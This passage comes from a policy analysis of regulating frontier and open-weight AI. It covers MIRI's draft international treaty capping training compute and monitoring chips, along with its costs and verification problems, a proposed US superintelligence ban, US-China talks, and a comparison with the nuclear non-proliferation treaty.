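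| Speed of the frontier under the law | Capabilities that become open later than they would now |
|---|---|
| 90% of the present speed | Those more than 36 months away |
| 80% | Those more than 16 months away |
| 50% | Those more than 4 months away |

Everything nearer than that would reach attackers sooner, and defenders would get no head start unless the developer arranged one before release. Because internal models are exempt, a company could also keep its best model private and use it for its own research, or sell access to a few chosen customers if the law did not count them as the public. Gold's rule would then encourage the secret use of AI to build better AI, which is the danger that pacing is meant to reduce.

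### A treaty that limits training

All the national rules leave out developers in other countries. In 2023 Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide ban on training AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China with four main instruments:

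1. Training: nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring.
2. Chips: governments find existing AI chips and track new ones. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility.
3. Research: members prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify.
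4. Enforcement: members deny chips to countries outside the treaty, impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt dangerous projects.

The treaty covers open-weight developers because it applies before they have any weights to publish. Its rules are the same whatever the developer's motives, nationality or licence. The table compares the treaty's thresholds with those of the other rules, using Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5.

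| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Kimi K2.5 relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| American testing bill | 10^26 | 0.06 times |
| EU systemic risk | 10^25 | 0.58 times |
| MIRI's ban on training | 10^24 | 5.8 times |
| MIRI's approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 580 times |

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b also exceed the training limit, the first by a factor of about four and the second by about five. Existing models would remain available, and the treaty would hardly affect people who run them. Holding the weights of Kimi K3 in memory at 4 bits takes 18 H100s, just over the limit of 16 for unmonitored chips. Ten newer H200s also have enough memory, and they count as less than 16 H100s.

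The chip limit is meant to make hidden training too slow to matter. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations but almost five years to reach 10^24.

Better methods would soon weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same capability out of reach, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years, or within two at the sixfold rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore want to restrict research too, although they say this is normally a bad idea.

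Progress since the draft has already loosened the training limit. If efficiency rose sixfold in a year, 10^24 operations now achieve roughly what 6 × 10^24 did then, and Kimi K2.5's training used about 6 × 10^24.

### What the treaty would cost

The ban on research would especially affect open developers. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, and a new technique such as DeepSeek's GRPO could become illegal to develop or share. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. Governments would interview these people, gather intelligence on them and encourage whistleblowers. The prohibition is meant to be narrow, and the draft exempts uses such as self-driving cars, but officials would have to judge which ideas might lead to superintelligence before anyone had tried them.

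Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people could end up controlling it. The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Someone who doubts this would see the treaty as a large and certain loss of liberty in exchange for protection from an uncertain danger. The treaty could also last for decades, so temporary powers might become permanent.

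Verification would be expensive and intrusive. Inspectors would need physical access, since methods for checking remotely what a chip is computing are still immature, and inspections could reveal commercial or military secrets. Governments would first have to find the chips by combining sales records, intelligence and data on electricity use. This would be difficult, as the dispute over the number of smuggled chips in China shows. A treaty would make the search easier in one respect, because China's government would be helping to find chips instead of trying to obtain them.

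Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft needs political support it did not have in 2025, so they suggest starting with transparency and measures that build trust. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. By those estimates, even a two-country agreement would gain much more time than the voluntary restrictions of 2026.

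### The superintelligence bill and the US–China talks

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would impose a national ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

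The bill's definition of superintelligence could cover open weights, though its summary doesn't mention them. The definition includes a system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. An American developer would therefore have to consider what others could turn its published weights into, as in the worst-case tests that Tse and colleagues recommend. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but it could not do so once copies had spread. Developers in other countries would not face a ban unless the United States persuaded their governments to adopt one, and the bill makes it national policy to seek such agreements.

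Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. The United States then announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control (Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). None of these reported outcomes deals with open weights. The incident channel could spread a warning about a dangerous published model, but only after people had begun to download it.

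Hedlin thinks an agreement to restrict open weights would be easier to reach if the United States and China both published frontier models. An American proposal now would mainly affect Chinese companies and could look like an attempt to weaken a competitor. If both countries had strong open models, each government would give up something comparable. This is plausible, although it would mean building more of the models that the agreement would restrict.

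An agreement limited to biological weapons may be more realistic. Amodei thinks China could accept it out of self-interest, since a pandemic would spread to China too. The agreement could require both countries to test models for dangerous biological knowledge before publication, even if their disputes over chips, trade or the pace of AI remained unsettled. It would not remove cyber capabilities from open models or address recursive self-improvement.

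### The comparison with nuclear weapons

MIRI's draft borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The treaty shows that rival powers can cooperate to restrict a dangerous technology and admit inspectors. Many people credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states low, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining and North Korea did so after leaving.

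AI chips are a reasonable counterpart to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and difficult to make, but model weights have no nuclear counterpart. A country that builds a bomb cannot give everyone a copy at almost no cost, so the nuclear treaty could survive a few failures. An AI treaty could fail if a model's weights were published even once, so it has to prevent training, whereas the nuclear treaty let five states keep the weapons they already had.

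The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also does not fall several-fold each year, so nuclear inspectors can use much the same thresholds for decades. AI inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips or stop the research that makes small groups dangerous. Few businesses need highly enriched uranium, but millions of people use AI chips every day through ordinary services, so any mistake in setting the threshold for chips would affect far more legitimate work.
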